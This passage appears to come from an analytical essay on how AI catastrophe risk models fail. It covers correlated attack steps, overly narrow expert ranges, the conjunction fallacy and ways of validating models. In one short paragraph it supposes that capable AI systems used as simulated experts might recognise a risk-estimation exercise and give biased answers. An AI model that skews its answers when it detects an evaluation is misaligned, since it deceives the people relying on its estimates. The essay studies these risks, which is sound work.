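Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and attackers on average succeed at each one half of the time. A modeller who assumes the steps are independent gets

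$$0.5^5 \approx 3.1\%.$$

Now suppose that half the attackers have a powerful AI system and succeed at each step 90 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 10 percent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 percent, but the overall chance of success is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^5) \approx 29.5\%.$$

Assuming independence makes the attack look more than nine times less likely than it is.

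SaferAI reduces this error by asking experts for the chance of success at each step, given that the attacker succeeded at the one before. In the example, the correct answers would be 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 percent. To give these answers, experts would have to realise that an attacker who gets past the first step is probably one of the capable ones, which is easy to overlook. The method also leaves out some connections between the four main quantities. For instance, more people are likely to attempt an attack that has a better chance of working.

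Ignoring a connection can also make the risk look too high. If an attacker has two alternative routes, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and the routes are assumed to be independent, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent. If a single defence blocks both or neither, the chance is 50 percent. SaferAI assumes independence between separate routes, so its models could overstate the risk in some places and understate it in others. For a catastrophe that requires a long chain of successes, the understatement is probably larger.

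Jackson and colleagues expect capabilities to be highly correlated, because an AI system that helps with one stage of an attack will often help with the next. How to include these correlations in a model remains an open question. Each correlation adds a number that someone has to estimate, and uncertainty about these numbers can cancel out the benefit of including the correlations.

### Ranges that are too narrow

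However a modeller combines the judgements, the tail depends on whether experts know how uncertain they should be. In experiments that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa began in the late 1960s, people gave ranges that they considered 98 percent certain to contain the right answer. In one large set of responses, the right answer fell outside the range 34 percent of the time, instead of the expected 2 percent. After the participants had seen their results and tried again, the figure was 19 percent.

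SaferAI uses a question format designed to reduce this overconfidence. An expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then states how likely the range is to contain the truth. Speirs-Bridge and co-authors (2010) tested the format on experts in public health and ecology. After the researchers adjusted the ranges to a common confidence level of 80 percent, 68 percent of them contained the truth. This was a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but the ranges were still too narrow.

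The remaining error is much more serious in the tail. If the expert's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, and a range that should contain 80 percent of outcomes contains only 68 percent, the expert's standard deviation is about 22 percent too small. An outcome to which the expert assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance then has a chance of about 1 in 120.

Another remedy is to give more weight to experts who judge their uncertainty well. Roger Cooke developed a method in which experts first answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows. Their scores depend on how often their ranges contain the truth and how narrow the ranges are. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies, setting aside some of these questions for the test. Weighting experts by their scores beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines accuracy and narrowness. The advantage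 came from narrower ranges, which were somewhat less statistically accurate on the questions set aside than the equally weighted ranges. This makes the method less attractive for estimating a catastrophe, where a wider range may be safer.

Murray and colleagues gave their nine experts equal weight, but checked whether people who disagreed with the group also gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. Questions with known answers would be a better check, but they would have to be about something other than an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' ranges for 2025 were about right for AI benchmarks but too narrow for revenue, so skill on one kind of question may not carry over to estimates of harm.

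Simulated experts have not solved the problem either. SaferAI's published prompt warns that the model has been overconfident in the past, yet in the cyber study the simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human ones. Jackson and colleagues are also concerned about circularity, because the same kind of system both poses the danger and estimates it. More capable systems might also recognise such an exercise and give biased answers.

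### Stories that seem too likely

Experts can err in the other direction when they judge a whole story at once. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was 0.47 percent for both and 0.14 percent for the suspension.

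People can easily make the same mistake with a detailed AI scenario, because each event makes the next seem natural. Ten events that each have a 90 percent chance, given the ones before, have only a 35 percent chance of all happening. SaferAI's method avoids this error by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Carpenter and colleagues' proposal is more prone to it, because underwriters would estimate the probability of a full narrative.

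Philip Tetlock describes a related effect of scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts imagined several possible futures for Canada or Japan in detail and judged how likely each was. The exercise raised their estimates so much that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 percent. Flexible thinkers, who were generally the better forecasters, were more affected than people who stuck to one big idea.

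An analyst can scale such probabilities down until they add up to 100 percent. If three futures have probabilities of 60, 50 and 40 percent, dividing each by 1.5 gives 40, 33 and 27. This corrects the total, but a future that received more attention than the others keeps its advantage.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can also reduce errors. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. About 65 percent of participants gave a higher figure for the second question, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. When the researchers asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only about 25 percent made the mistake. An expert could estimate how many of 100 companies would suffer a given attack. This is harder for a loss of control, which has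 no obvious group of similar cases.

### Testing a model without a catastrophe

SaferAI tested its review process by planting errors. The researchers changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned a cybersecurity expert that some values might be false. He objected to all three. For one step, they had raised the estimate from 50 to 85 percent, and he suggested about 60.

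This is encouraging, though it involved one person who knew to look for mistakes. It also provides little evidence about the tail. The expert's correction brought the central value close to the team's original, but his range for that step was 40 to 80 percent, which left out much of the uncertainty in the team's range of 20 to 90.

Workshop participants did not settle how much evidence would justify trusting a risk model. Controlled trials can partly test a model by measuring how much better people perform single steps with AI than without it. Modellers can also check whether small changes to the inputs alter which factors matter most. Jackson and colleagues point out that stable results would show only that a model is internally consistent. Comparisons with a world without AI will also become harder as attackers use AI in ways that incident reports do not record.

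They recommend using several models with different structures, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of the risk but show the same safety measure reducing it most. The recommendation seems sensible, provided the models don't all leave out the same thing. Some current models do share a weakness, since researchers under time pressure may underestimate catastrophic outcomes, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns.

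### Which way the errors lean

Models that break a harm into steps and report an average loss probably tend to understate extreme outcomes. The clearest reason is that they replace the spread of possible losses with uncertainty about the mean, which can hide a disaster even when every expert knows about it and gives it the right probability. Missing routes to harm and overly narrow ranges add to the understatement. Treating steps as independent usually does too when a harm needs a long chain of them. Assumptions such as unrestricted access for attackers push estimates up, but they mostly raise the estimated losses from attacks already in the model and do not add the missing extreme outcomes.

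The bias can reverse when an expert gives a single probability to a vivid story. A modeller could check for both errors by asking one group about the separate steps and another about the whole harm, without the story. Both groups should estimate the chance of exceeding a stated level of damage in a given year, which avoids the problem with averages. If their answers differed by a factor of ten, the modeller could question both groups before putting either figure into a simulator, asking the first about dependence between steps and routes to the harm that it had missed, and the second about the steps it had assumed.
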